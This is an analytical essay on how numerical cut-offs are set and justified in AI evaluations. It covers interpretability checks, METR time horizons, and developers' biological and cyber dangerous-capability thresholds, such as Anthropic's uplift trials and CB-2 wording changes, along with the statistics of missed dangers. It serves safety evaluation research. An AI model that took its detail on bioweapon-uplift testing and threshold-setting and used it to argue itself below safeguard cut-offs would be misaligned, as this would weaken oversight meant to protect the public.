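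Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small change in the required success rate can therefore also move the horizon by many minutes.

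Even the 50 percent level is hard to estimate when a test contains few tasks that a model fails half the time. In May 2026, METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

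METR gives a weaker reason for another of its cut-offs. It excluded a benchmark from its main comparison of different fields if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, and METR considers this link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful. This explains why a cut-off is needed, but not why it should be 0.25 rather than 0.2 or 0.3. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge making many "somewhat arbitrary choices" in their analysis, and they repeated it with alternatives to see whether the results changed.

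### Five percent of the effect or three times the noise

Some researchers base a cut-off on the precision of their measurements. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 neurons that influence a model's answer. For example, a model correctly answers "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. If the neurons are given the activations they had when the model was asked only who the main character is, the answer often changes to "Simba". Yavuz measured this effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, for every subset of the 12 neurons.

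One aim was to find pairs of neurons that interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

A pair counted as interacting if the size of I exceeded 5 percent of the whole group's effect or three times the noise floor, whichever was larger. The noise came mainly from a low-precision number format, which can give slightly different results when the same calculation is run differently. Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets per question with a different batch size and took the largest discrepancy as the noise floor, which ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits across the models.

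The noise floor helps to establish that an interaction is real, while the 5 percent is meant to exclude interactions too small to matter. Yavuz gives no reason for either the factor of three or the 5 percent, but the factor of three is easy to justify. The formula combines three measured effects, so if each is wrong by up to the noise floor, the calculated interaction can be wrong by up to three times as much. The true maximum error may be higher, because 30 subsets are a small sample of the 4,096.

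No similar argument supports the 5 percent cut-off, but it probably affected few results. Copying the activations typically raised the new answer's logit by about 4 and lowered the correct answer's by almost 4. Five percent of this combined effect is about 0.4 logits, which is near the bottom of the range for three times the noise floor (0.375 to 1.5). At the noisiest setting, an interaction almost a fifth as large as the combined effect would not have counted. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs passed, and Yavuz rightly notes that smaller interactions may have gone unnoticed.

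A round-number cut-off can fail when researchers do not yet know the scale of their results, as happened earlier in the same project. In a pilot experiment on capital cities, a subset of neurons had to halve the model's preference for the correct answer. None of the 4,096 subsets did, and in the final version of the experiment, removing all 12 neurons reduced the preference by only 27 percent. Yavuz switched to cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70 percent of the effect of removing all 12, which at least some subsets could reach.

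### Six failures turned into checks

Other rules come from specific mistakes. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson describes six problems from a research programme on how four language models represent morality and refuse requests. Each problem led to a check for later experiments.

| Measurement | Misleading impression | What exposed the problem | Resulting check |
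|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between a direction and a "moral" subspace | A low overlap means that the direction has nothing to do with morality | Known moral directions did not beat random ones | The positive control must beat the null |
| Activations in Llama-3.1 | One extreme dimension distorts every result | The dimension was not extreme at the token under study | Look for extreme dimensions at the position measured |
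| Overlap of random directions | No direction stands out from chance | The random directions scored close to the maximum | Rescale each dimension and repeat |
| Contributions of a model's components | The contributions are accurate | They added up to 3.05 times the total | The sum must be between 0.90 and 1.10 of the total |
| Effect of reasoning for and against refusal | Reasoning can cause a refusal but never reverse one | The model already refused nearly all the requests used to test reversal | Use a graded series of interventions |
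| Comparison of two models at the same layer | Llama's decision is unusually one-sided | Llama had already decided before that layer | Compare the models before either has decided |

A cut-off based on a random control becomes meaningless when the control itself scores close to the maximum. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that varied in the same way as the model's activations and measured how much they overlapped with the moral subspace. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounted for 59 percent of the variation, so almost all the random directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of their overlap was 0.92 out of 1, which left almost no room for a real result to exceed it. In OLMo-3, which had no such dimension, the 95th percentile was 0.26.

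Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation removed most of the problem, but whether a direction scored above its controls could still depend on which correction was used. In one case, the direction associated with refusal scored 0.20 after this rescaling, above the controls' 0.10. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the extreme dimensions, the refusal direction scored 0.21 and the controls scored 0.45 to 0.55. When corrections disagree like this, the rule is to measure at another position or with another prompt format rather than pick one of the corrections.

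The programme required the contributions to add up to at least 0.90 of the total. This check could catch missing components but not overcounting, so an incorrect sum of 3.05 had already passed it. The calculation had skipped a normalisation step that OLMo-3 applies after each block of the network. Including that step changed the sum to 0.9999.

### A fixed limit of 30 and its replacement

The problem with the moral subspace arose at the last token before the model's reply, where the decision to refuse takes shape. Known moral directions, the positive control, scored between 0.40 and 0.47 there, below the null of 0.557, which is the 95th percentile for random directions. Reblitz-Richardson describes the control as scoring below random directions, but a typical random direction would score about 0.45 by the paper's rough formula. The test therefore could not tell moral directions from random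 ones, and a low score for the refusal direction would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

The cause was that activations at this token vary in only a few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio, calculated from the variances λ along the principal directions of the activations:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 10 if ten directions share all the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. At the decision token, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in the four models. In a space with so few effective dimensions, even a random direction overlaps substantially with a three-dimensional subspace.

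The programme's original rule rejected any position with a ratio below 30. But the ratio also depends on the number of samples, because n samples cannot vary in more than n − 1 dimensions. With 64 samples, ordinary positions within a request had ratios between 22 and 29 and failed, even though sampling alone could explain values that low. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that a limit of 30 makes sense only with about 120 samples or more.

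The new rule compares the ratio with three references: the maximum possible for the sample, the ratio at other positions in the same texts, and the ratio after shuffling each dimension separately, which keeps its variance but removes its correlations with the others. The decision tokens were at 4 to 8 percent of the shuffled value. The rule is better than a fixed number because the references change with the sample. The researcher still has to use judgement, because the checklist rejects positions at "a few percent" of the shuffled value without giving an exact boundary.

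The rule can also reject a sound measurement. GPT-OSS-20B's decision token was at 8 percent of its shuffled value, so the rule would flag it, but the positive control there beat the null by 0.53 to 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the rate of wrong rejections is unknown apart from this case, and treats the positive control as the deciding check. Even if the four models were a random sample, one mistaken flag in four would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 1 and 81 percent.

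### How much does catching six out of six prove?

A rule built from past failures is like a classifier trained on a few examples of a single class. Its author designed it to recognise those examples, so its success on them is little evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

Even if the six failures were a random sample and the checks already existed when they occurred, a perfect record on them would be compatible, at the one-sided 95 percent level, with a true miss rate of up to about 39 percent. If the checks catch a share c of all failures, the chance that they catch all six is c⁶, which is at least 5 percent when c is at least 0.05<sup>1/6</sup>, or about 0.61.

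The actual evidence is even weaker, because each check was built in response to one kind of failure and so has essentially one example behind it. Catching one failure out of one is consistent with a miss rate of up to 95 percent. The failures were also not a random sample. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the list includes only those that somebody caught, so we can't tell from it how many others produced a plausible number and went unnoticed.

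Some errors did escape the checks for a while. One of the programme's published papers reported that the late layers of a network were 7 to 15 times as fragile as the early ones. After correction for the scale of the activations, the ratio was about 2. A fresh review found this error after publication. The repair for one of the six problems also needed correcting. In a graded series of prompts, an internal measurement moved steadily away from refusal, which seemed to confirm the model's change in behaviour. But measurements along about one in five random directions moved just as far.

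The best defence of rules built from past failures is that they respond to actual errors, and that nobody has a larger collection of known failures to learn from. The rules also put little burden on researchers, who may only have to take another measurement after a wrong rejection, while a missed fault can lead them to publish a false result.

The comparison with a classifier also doesn't fit some of the checks, because they follow from logic rather than from examples. Contributions that are supposed to add up to a total should do so in any network, and a test that cannot separate a positive control from random directions cannot show that something is absent. One failure is enough to show that such a check was missing. The cut-offs used in the checks are less well justified. Reblitz-Richardson's example shows why the sum needs an upper limit, but not why the limit should be 1.10 rather than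 1.05 or 1.20.

Testing the checks on failures that weren't used to design them would give a real estimate of the miss rate. The sample sizes required are the same as for null cases. If the checks caught all of 29 new failures, we could say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 10 percent. Catching all of 59 would lower that limit to 5 percent.

Researchers could deliberately introduce faults instead of waiting for 59 to happen by accident. For example, they could skip a normalisation step or copy activations to the wrong position, then ask colleagues who do not know which experiments are faulty to apply the checks. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so adding errors from other research groups would help.

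Known-good cases are just as important, because they reveal wrong rejections. For the participation ratio, these would be directions known to be present at positions where the activations vary in few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson identifies such cases as missing. With both known-good and known-faulty cases, researchers could count the wrong rejections and missed faults at several limits, then replace a round number such as 1.10 with a limit chosen for its error rates.

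## How much help or capability counts as dangerous?

A cut-off for danger should depend on what would happen if somebody misused the AI system, which error rates alone cannot show. Developers justify their cut-offs with a model of harm, a human baseline or the judgement of specialists who have tested the system.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of its new models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, contains examples of all three. Anthropic wanted to know whether either model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. A model with that capability needs stricter safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Most of the tests were meant to rule the capability out.

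### A fivefold uplift that nobody could reach

In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic decided, based on its threat analysis, that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk and that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable.

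The control group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic calculated uplifts of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

As in the planning trial, a baseline of 25 percent limits the ratio to 4, so no model could have reached the upper cut-off. The table shows how the cut-offs depend on the control group's score.

| Score without the model | Highest possible ratio | Score with the model needed for 2.8 times | Score with the model needed for 5 times |
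|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 50% |
| 16% | 6.25 | 45% | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | Impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

If the control group scored above about 36 percent, every model would fall within the acceptable range, however much it helped. A control group can score higher because its members are more skilled or the graders more lenient, and neither makes the model safer. Developers who use a ratio should therefore estimate the control group's score in a pilot and check that a model could reach the cut-off.

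Anthropic also counted a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as a significant risk, but did not define the term where it set this cut-off. If raw uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores, it could not exceed 0.75, so this cut-off was unreachable too. If it is the average score of the group with the model, the cut-off was reachable, and the group using Opus 4 scored 17 points below it. The second meaning seems more likely, because the cut-off would then cover a very capable model even when the control group scores too high for a fivefold ratio to be possible. Under that meaning, the acceptable range ended at 70 percent and significant risk began at 80 percent.

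### Why 2.53 did not clear Claude Opus 4

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the range that Anthropic had called acceptable. But Anthropic judged it too close to the cut-off to rule out the capability, and released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did rule out the capability for Sonnet 4.

The trial's small size supports this caution. Anthropic reported scores of 25 ± 13 percent for the control group and 63 ± 13 percent for the Opus 4 group. If 13 points is the standard deviation between participants and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the Opus 4 average to the control average runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If 13 points is already the 95 percent margin for each average, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include the cut-off of 2.8. Opus 4 would have been exactly on the cut-off if the control group had averaged 22.5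 percent instead of 25, and in a group of nine, one participant scoring about 23 points lower would have lowered the average that much.

Anthropic could have required the whole interval to lie below 2.8 before ruling the capability out. If the reported margins are standard deviations, Sonnet 4 would have passed this test, with an interval of about 1.2 to 2.5, and Opus 4 would have failed it. Those results match Anthropic's decisions, and a stated rule would have let outsiders check them.

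The choice of 2.8 and 5 is harder to assess because Anthropic did not publish the threat analysis behind them. It said it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It also described written plans as a much weaker test than a real attempt, which would require materials, practical skills and persistence. All participants made critical errors, so even a score of 63 percent did not mean a workable plan.

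### Cut-offs based on experts

Anthropic used different kinds of cut-offs for other tests in the same system card:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
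| Four benchmarks of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Extended conversations with biosecurity specialists | None, only the specialists' overall judgement | Substantially increased risk in some areas |

The thresholds of 22.1 percent and 27 of 33 both come from comparisons with experts, but the second is stricter. A model passes the virology test by matching the average expert. On the weapons questions, a typical expert would probably match or beat the usual expert standard about half the time, so a model would have to be clearly better than most experts to reach 27. Opus 4's score of 17 was close to the level of a typical expert, although Anthropic described it as well below the threshold of concern. Anthropic also warned that the human grading of these questions was unreliable.

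For the long tasks, the result depends on how many attempts the model gets. Opus 4's 72 percent is the share of cases in which at least one of five attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 22 percent of the time, and the same model would score about 92 percent with ten attempts, well above the rule-in threshold. A cut-off for such a score has to specify the number of attempts, which should reflect how many a real attacker could make and whether the attacker could recognise a correct answer.

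Opus 4's 83 percent on the other task was its best score in five attempts. The score exceeded the rule-in threshold and increased Anthropic's concern, but Anthropic still described the capability as not ruled out. So neither this score nor a result on the safe side of another cut-off settled whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic based its decision on all the evidence together and published no rule for combining it.

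### What happens when models pass the human baseline?

A human baseline is most useful for ruling out a capability. If a model knows much less than an expert, it probably cannot replace one. If the model passes the baseline, evaluators can no longer rule the capability out this way, but they haven't shown that a novice with the model could do an expert's work, because a knowledge test leaves out most of the job.

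A baseline stops being useful for decisions once all new models pass it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, had already beaten the experts' 22.1 percent, so Anthropic considered the virology test saturated in May 2025. Anthropic reports a score of 58 percent in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, and a model would now have to score less than half that to fall below the old cut-off.

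Anthropic still uses 22.1 percent for the virology test and 80 percent for the long tasks, but now calls them "benchmarks of notable capability". Mythos 5.1 exceeded both, scoring 81 and 87 percent on the long tasks. In 2025, a score above 80 percent was supposed to establish that a model had the capability, but by 2026 it was one of several signs that the model "may" have it.

The cut-off for another test, which had ten targets, changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, a model reached the cut-off if it fully succeeded on one target against several screening methods. In 2026, even the "low concern" level required success on all ten targets against at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one target. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work in practice.

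Developers can also replace a saturated baseline with a harder one. Anthropic now uses a modelling and design task that 57 highly skilled people have been tested on. It set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the top score. Across eight attempts, Mythos 5.1's average exceeded the 75th percentile on both measures used for the benchmarks, and one attempt beat the top human score on prediction.

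The top score is a poor cut-off because it depends on how many people take part. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 57 people will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 570 about 3.1. The 75th percentile is about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean however many people take part, although a larger sample gives a more precise estimate.

Without a human baseline, developers sometimes compare a model with its predecessor. In 2025 Anthropic did this for a set of difficult biology questions, treating a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a more advanced capability was absent. Opus 4 scored 45 percent and Sonnet 3.7 scored 41 percent, a difference well within the margins of error. But five successive gains of 4 points would add up to 20 points, even though each gain could fall within the margins of error. Anthropic recognised this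 problem and did not rely on the comparison to rule the capability out. Comparing every new model with the same early model would reveal the accumulated change.

### Deriving a cut-off from expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common method for developers, based on expected harm. For each way j in which someone could misuse a model, the expected harm per year is

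E[H<sub>j</sub>] = N<sub>j</sub> × P<sub>j</sub> × h<sub>j</sub>

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when one does. The harm added by AI is the difference between expected harm with and without the model, summed over all the ways:

ΔE[H] = Σ<sub>j</sub> (E[H<sub>j</sub>]<sup>AI</sup> − E[H<sub>j</sub>]<sup>baseline</sup>)

The result also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by 1 for public access, by less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly by more than 1 if anyone can download and modify the model.

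Somebody still has to decide how much added harm is tolerable. If T is that amount and the model affects only the chance of success in one kind of attack, the highest acceptable uplift ratio is

k = 1 + T / (N × P × h)

Suppose one attack is attempted each year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year. If society would tolerate 20 more, AI could triple the chance of success before reaching that limit, so k is 3. But if the chance without AI is actually 1 in 10,000, k is 21, and if it is 1 in 100, k is 1.2. A tenfold error in the baseline can therefore change the cut-off from a modest uplift to a very large or barely measurable one.

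For cyberattacks, at least some baseline data exist. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. They use $1 billion as a rough reference for tolerable harm, since California's AI safety law treats an incident as catastrophic at that level of damage. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, restricted access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

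Most of the other inputs are their own guesses, and the $1 billion legal limit applies to a single incident rather than a year. Within their model, the conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm is fairly robust, because the low end of the baseline estimate is still about $14 billion. But the model is too uncertain to establish exactly how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

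For cyberattacks, they propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. They chose this cut-off because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and it does not depend on the dollar estimates. In ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice and Mythos Preview six times.

They require the lower end of a 95 percent interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the verdict. But they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one completion always triggers the rule. A model with a true completion rate of 5 percent would still have a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts and not triggering the rule. Requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive rate would prevent a single success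 from deciding the verdict, and running more attempts would reduce the chance of a miss.

Anterola and colleagues set their threshold for models that speed up AI research by looking for a standard that developers' existing policies share, rather than by calculating harm. They arrived at progress five times faster than the trend for at least three months. That amounts to a year of extra progress, the same as doubling the speed for a year. A shared standard is easier to agree on, but it will tend to be close to the most permissive developer's standard, and agreement does not show that anything below it is safe.

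### Why the formula gives no number for biology

The method requires the number of attempted attacks, their success rate, and the harm they cause. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe any of these reliably. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success:

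P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>6</sub>

Each p is the chance of completing a stage given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Errors in these estimates also multiply, so if all six were twice their true values, the overall estimate would be 64 times too high.

Under the formula, a model that raises the chance of completing one stage from 50 percent to certainty only doubles the overall chance, even if its answers are far better than an expert's. Anterola and colleagues therefore consider large gains in knowledge less important than gains at the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill. Attackers may have more than one route through some stages, which raises their chances. Two independent routes that each work 10 percent of the time give a 19 percent chance of completing the stage.

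Evidence is also scarcest for the later stages. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that still distinguishes between the best models, is broadly validated and covers the whole process. They also cite signs that automation is weakening the practical barriers, so a reassuring estimate could soon be out of date.

They do describe what a future cut-off might look like. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, a computer would simulate many combinations of those estimates, and the rule would apply if the 90th percentile of the overall uplift exceeded a chosen ratio. Most of that uplift would have to come from the hardest stages. A wider spread in the estimates makes the rule easier to trigger. With a median uplift of 1.2, for example, the 90th percentile might be 1.6 if the estimates are fairly precise and 2.3 if they are vaguer. This is suitably cautious, but better evidence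 could lift the restriction without any change in the model.

As an example, they suggest a ratio of 2, taken from Anthropic's trials, so the harm model would still depend on a number that was not derived from it. They report, without confidence intervals, that uplift in those trials was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, which is just short of the cut-off. These figures use a different score from the 2.53 in the 2025 card, so they are not part of the same series.

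### What do the developers' definitions require?

Developers define in words the capability they want to avoid, and use separate numbers to test for it. The table shows the definitions for help with known biological threats. It gives the Google and OpenAI definitions as Anterola and colleagues reported them in July 2026.

| Developer | Capability that triggers the threshold | A recent verdict |
|---|---|---|
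| Anthropic (CB-1) | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Treats Mythos 5.1 as having it (September 2026) |
| OpenAI (High) | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Treated GPT-5.5 as having it (April 2026) |
| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at a severe scale | Judged that Gemini 3 Pro did not have it (November 2025) |

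None of these definitions includes a number. "Significant", "meaningful" and "severe" leave the size of the effect to the developer's judgement. The effect also depends on what the model is compared with, since a model may help much more than the tools of 2021 but only a little more than the models already available.

Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards without deciding that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did so for GPT-5 in 2025, while saying it lacked definitive evidence. In discussing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it may spend less time on the question once the safeguards are in place. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, because a more precise verdict would not change what the developer does.

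Whether a policy has a threshold for a capability can matter more than where that threshold is set. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable at cyberattacks and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack more often than GPT-5.5, but Anterola and colleagues note that it triggered no threshold in Anthropic's policy because the policy had none for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

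The most disputed verdicts concern a higher threshold, CB-2, for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the April 2026 wording, a model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, develop weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that many existing models would cross the threshold if the wording were taken literally. The company said that such a reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

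In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic decided the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

Anthropic then changed the definition so that a model must "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons (*Risk Report*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company as saying that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. The verdict therefore depended more on the change of wording than on any test score.

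There is a good argument for the new wording. "Significantly help" could cover a model that only saves experts time on routine work, and a threshold that every model crosses cannot guide decisions. Replacing a rare specialist is also closer to removing a bottleneck. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition leaves out other ways a model could contribute. Under the harm formula, a model might replace no specialist and still raise expected harm by encouraging more teams to try or making capable teams more likely to succeed.

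The verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on expert judgement. Experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a simple search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the scale, and the third gave it a 0. The chemists' median is therefore 3 but their mean is 2, so a cut-off between those values would give opposite verdicts depending on which average is used.

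In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, worked on a defensive problem in agriculture. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of the two teams with relevant expertise from those of the three without it. With only five teams, this result does not show that the model can replace expertise. Even if both teams with relevant expertise had beaten all three others, chance would produce that ranking one time in ten, so the exercise could not have established an advantage for expertise at the 5 percent level.

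Anthropic based its decision mainly on the model's weaknesses, including unoriginal ideas, poor strategic judgement and overconfident technical estimates. Some outside reviewers agreed with the decision but criticised its reliance on a few experts and the lack of a published independent assessment. Independent experts with access to the unpublished data could at least test whether the decision depends on who does the rating.

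The same questions arose in November with Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, which implies a speedup of about 7.5 times, assuming eight-hour days. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross CB-2, but asks how much higher the number would have had to be to change Anthropic's verdict.

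Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a separate threshold, for automated research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold, partly because the company had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress due to AI. Mowshowitz notes that METR has since estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, and possibly as much as 3. If METR's estimate measures the same thing, 1.9 is as close to the cut-off of 2 as the 2.53 was to 2.8 in 2025, when Anthropic treated a near miss as a reason to apply the stricter safeguards.

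### Warning levels below the final threshold

When a threshold is defined as the ability to complete a whole attack, it is easier to show that a model has not crossed it than to show that it has. Developers cannot ethically test whether a model enables a real biological attack, so they rely on partial evidence. They can conclude that the model is below the threshold if they find one step where it falls short, but they need good evidence about every step to conclude that it has crossed.

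Developers already act before that point. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. It also applied expanded safeguards to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, while deciding that neither crossed CB-2. The safeguards may well have been appropriate, but no published cut-off required them, and it is hard to predict what evidence would lead Anthropic to add or remove them.

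One proposal is to keep the final thresholds and add warning levels below them. A developer would commit to specific safeguards if a model removed part of a bottleneck, without waiting for evidence about the whole process. The levels would use results a trial can measure, such as how long a task takes or how often a person has to correct the model. For instance, a developer could tighten access if a model tripled the speed of a difficult stage, and require an outside review if participants also needed fewer expert corrections.

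Such levels would have made the decisions on Mythos 5 and its successors easier to follow. The graders' estimate of 15 working days, for example, would have had a stated consequence. But someone would still have to justify the numbers by connecting them to harm. Otherwise, "three times as fast" is no better founded than 2.8 or 5. Developers might also set the levels where measurement is easiest, such as on tests of knowledge. Models would then reach the levels early and often, even if the stages that actually prevent an attack remained as difficult as before.

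## Should safety studies worry more about missed dangers than about false alarms?

The conventional 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power suit researchers who mainly want to avoid reporting false discoveries. Safety researchers, however, are looking for dangers, and missing one can lead a developer to release a harmful model without safeguards.

### A gain of 0.88 points out of 10

An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 helped people find dangerous biological information. The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks, and specialists graded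 the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. OpenAI tested each group separately on every task and measure, with a Bonferroni correction, and found no significant differences. But OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, without a correction.

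The correction made a small study much less sensitive. There were five tasks, five measures and two groups, so correcting for all 50 combinations would require a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, an uncorrected one-sided test has 80 percent power to detect a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.001 level, power for the same gain falls to about 25 percent.

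Critics focused on this correction, as Walsh (2024) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that corrections are meant for fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many comparisons and report whichever one works. He thought OpenAI should have used a single test to answer its one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate.

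The US drug regulator draws a similar distinction in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022). Under that guidance, researchers need a correction when success on any one of several outcomes would be enough, but not when they combine the outcomes into a single measure and test it once. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the correction by naming total accuracy as its main outcome in advance. Accuracy was a natural choice, so Marcus has a good case, but a summary measure that researchers choose afterwards is weaker evidence than one they committed to beforehand.

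OpenAI also checked whether the gains mattered in practice by counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. In principle only a 10 meant success, but OpenAI considered scores close to 10 concerning too. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 were not useful because too few people reached them on most tasks.

On almost every task, more people reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but again no difference was significant. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, four times as many as the 1 of 25 without it. But if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17 percent of the time.

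Marcus points out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks by this measure, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each task were a separate coin toss. But the same 50 experts did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable people, they would probably have done better on all five, so the probability of getting this result by chance is higher than 1 in 32.

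OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance, arguing that common statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while a missed danger may do much more harm. In its 1998 guidance on clinical trials, the FDA also considers missed side effects a greater concern than false alarms, although it still regards corrections for multiple tests as appropriate.

### What is the best significance level?

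The expected cost of a decision rule is

C = (1 − π) × α × F + π × β × M

Here π is the probability, before the study, that the model is dangerous. F is the loss from a false alarm, and M is the loss from a missed danger. As before, α is the significance level, and β is the chance of missing a dangerous model.

At the best cut-off, a tiny change in either direction would add as much to one cost as it removes from the other. If the results for harmless and dangerous models form bell curves of equal width, this happens at

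z = Δ/2 + ln(R)/Δ, where R = (1 − π)F / (πM)

The cut-off z and the dangerous effect Δ are both measured in standard errors. When R is 1, the best cut-off is halfway between no effect and the dangerous effect. If missed dangers become more harmful or more likely, R falls and the best cut-off moves down.

Suppose the model in the planning trial has a 10 percent chance of producing a dangerous uplift of 15 points, and otherwise has no effect. With 120 people in each group, the standard error is 5.6 points, so Δ is about 2.7. The table gives the best one-sided significance level for three values of M/F, with expected losses in units of one false alarm.

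| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best significance level | Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Expected cost at the best level | Expected cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.5% | 12.1 points | 30% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 times | 10% | 7.3 points | 8% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 100 times | 33% | 2.5 points | 1% | 0.42 | 1.54 |

The 5 percent level is reasonable in the first two rows but poor in the third, where it makes the expected loss almost four times its minimum. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators should accept false alarms on one in three harmless models.

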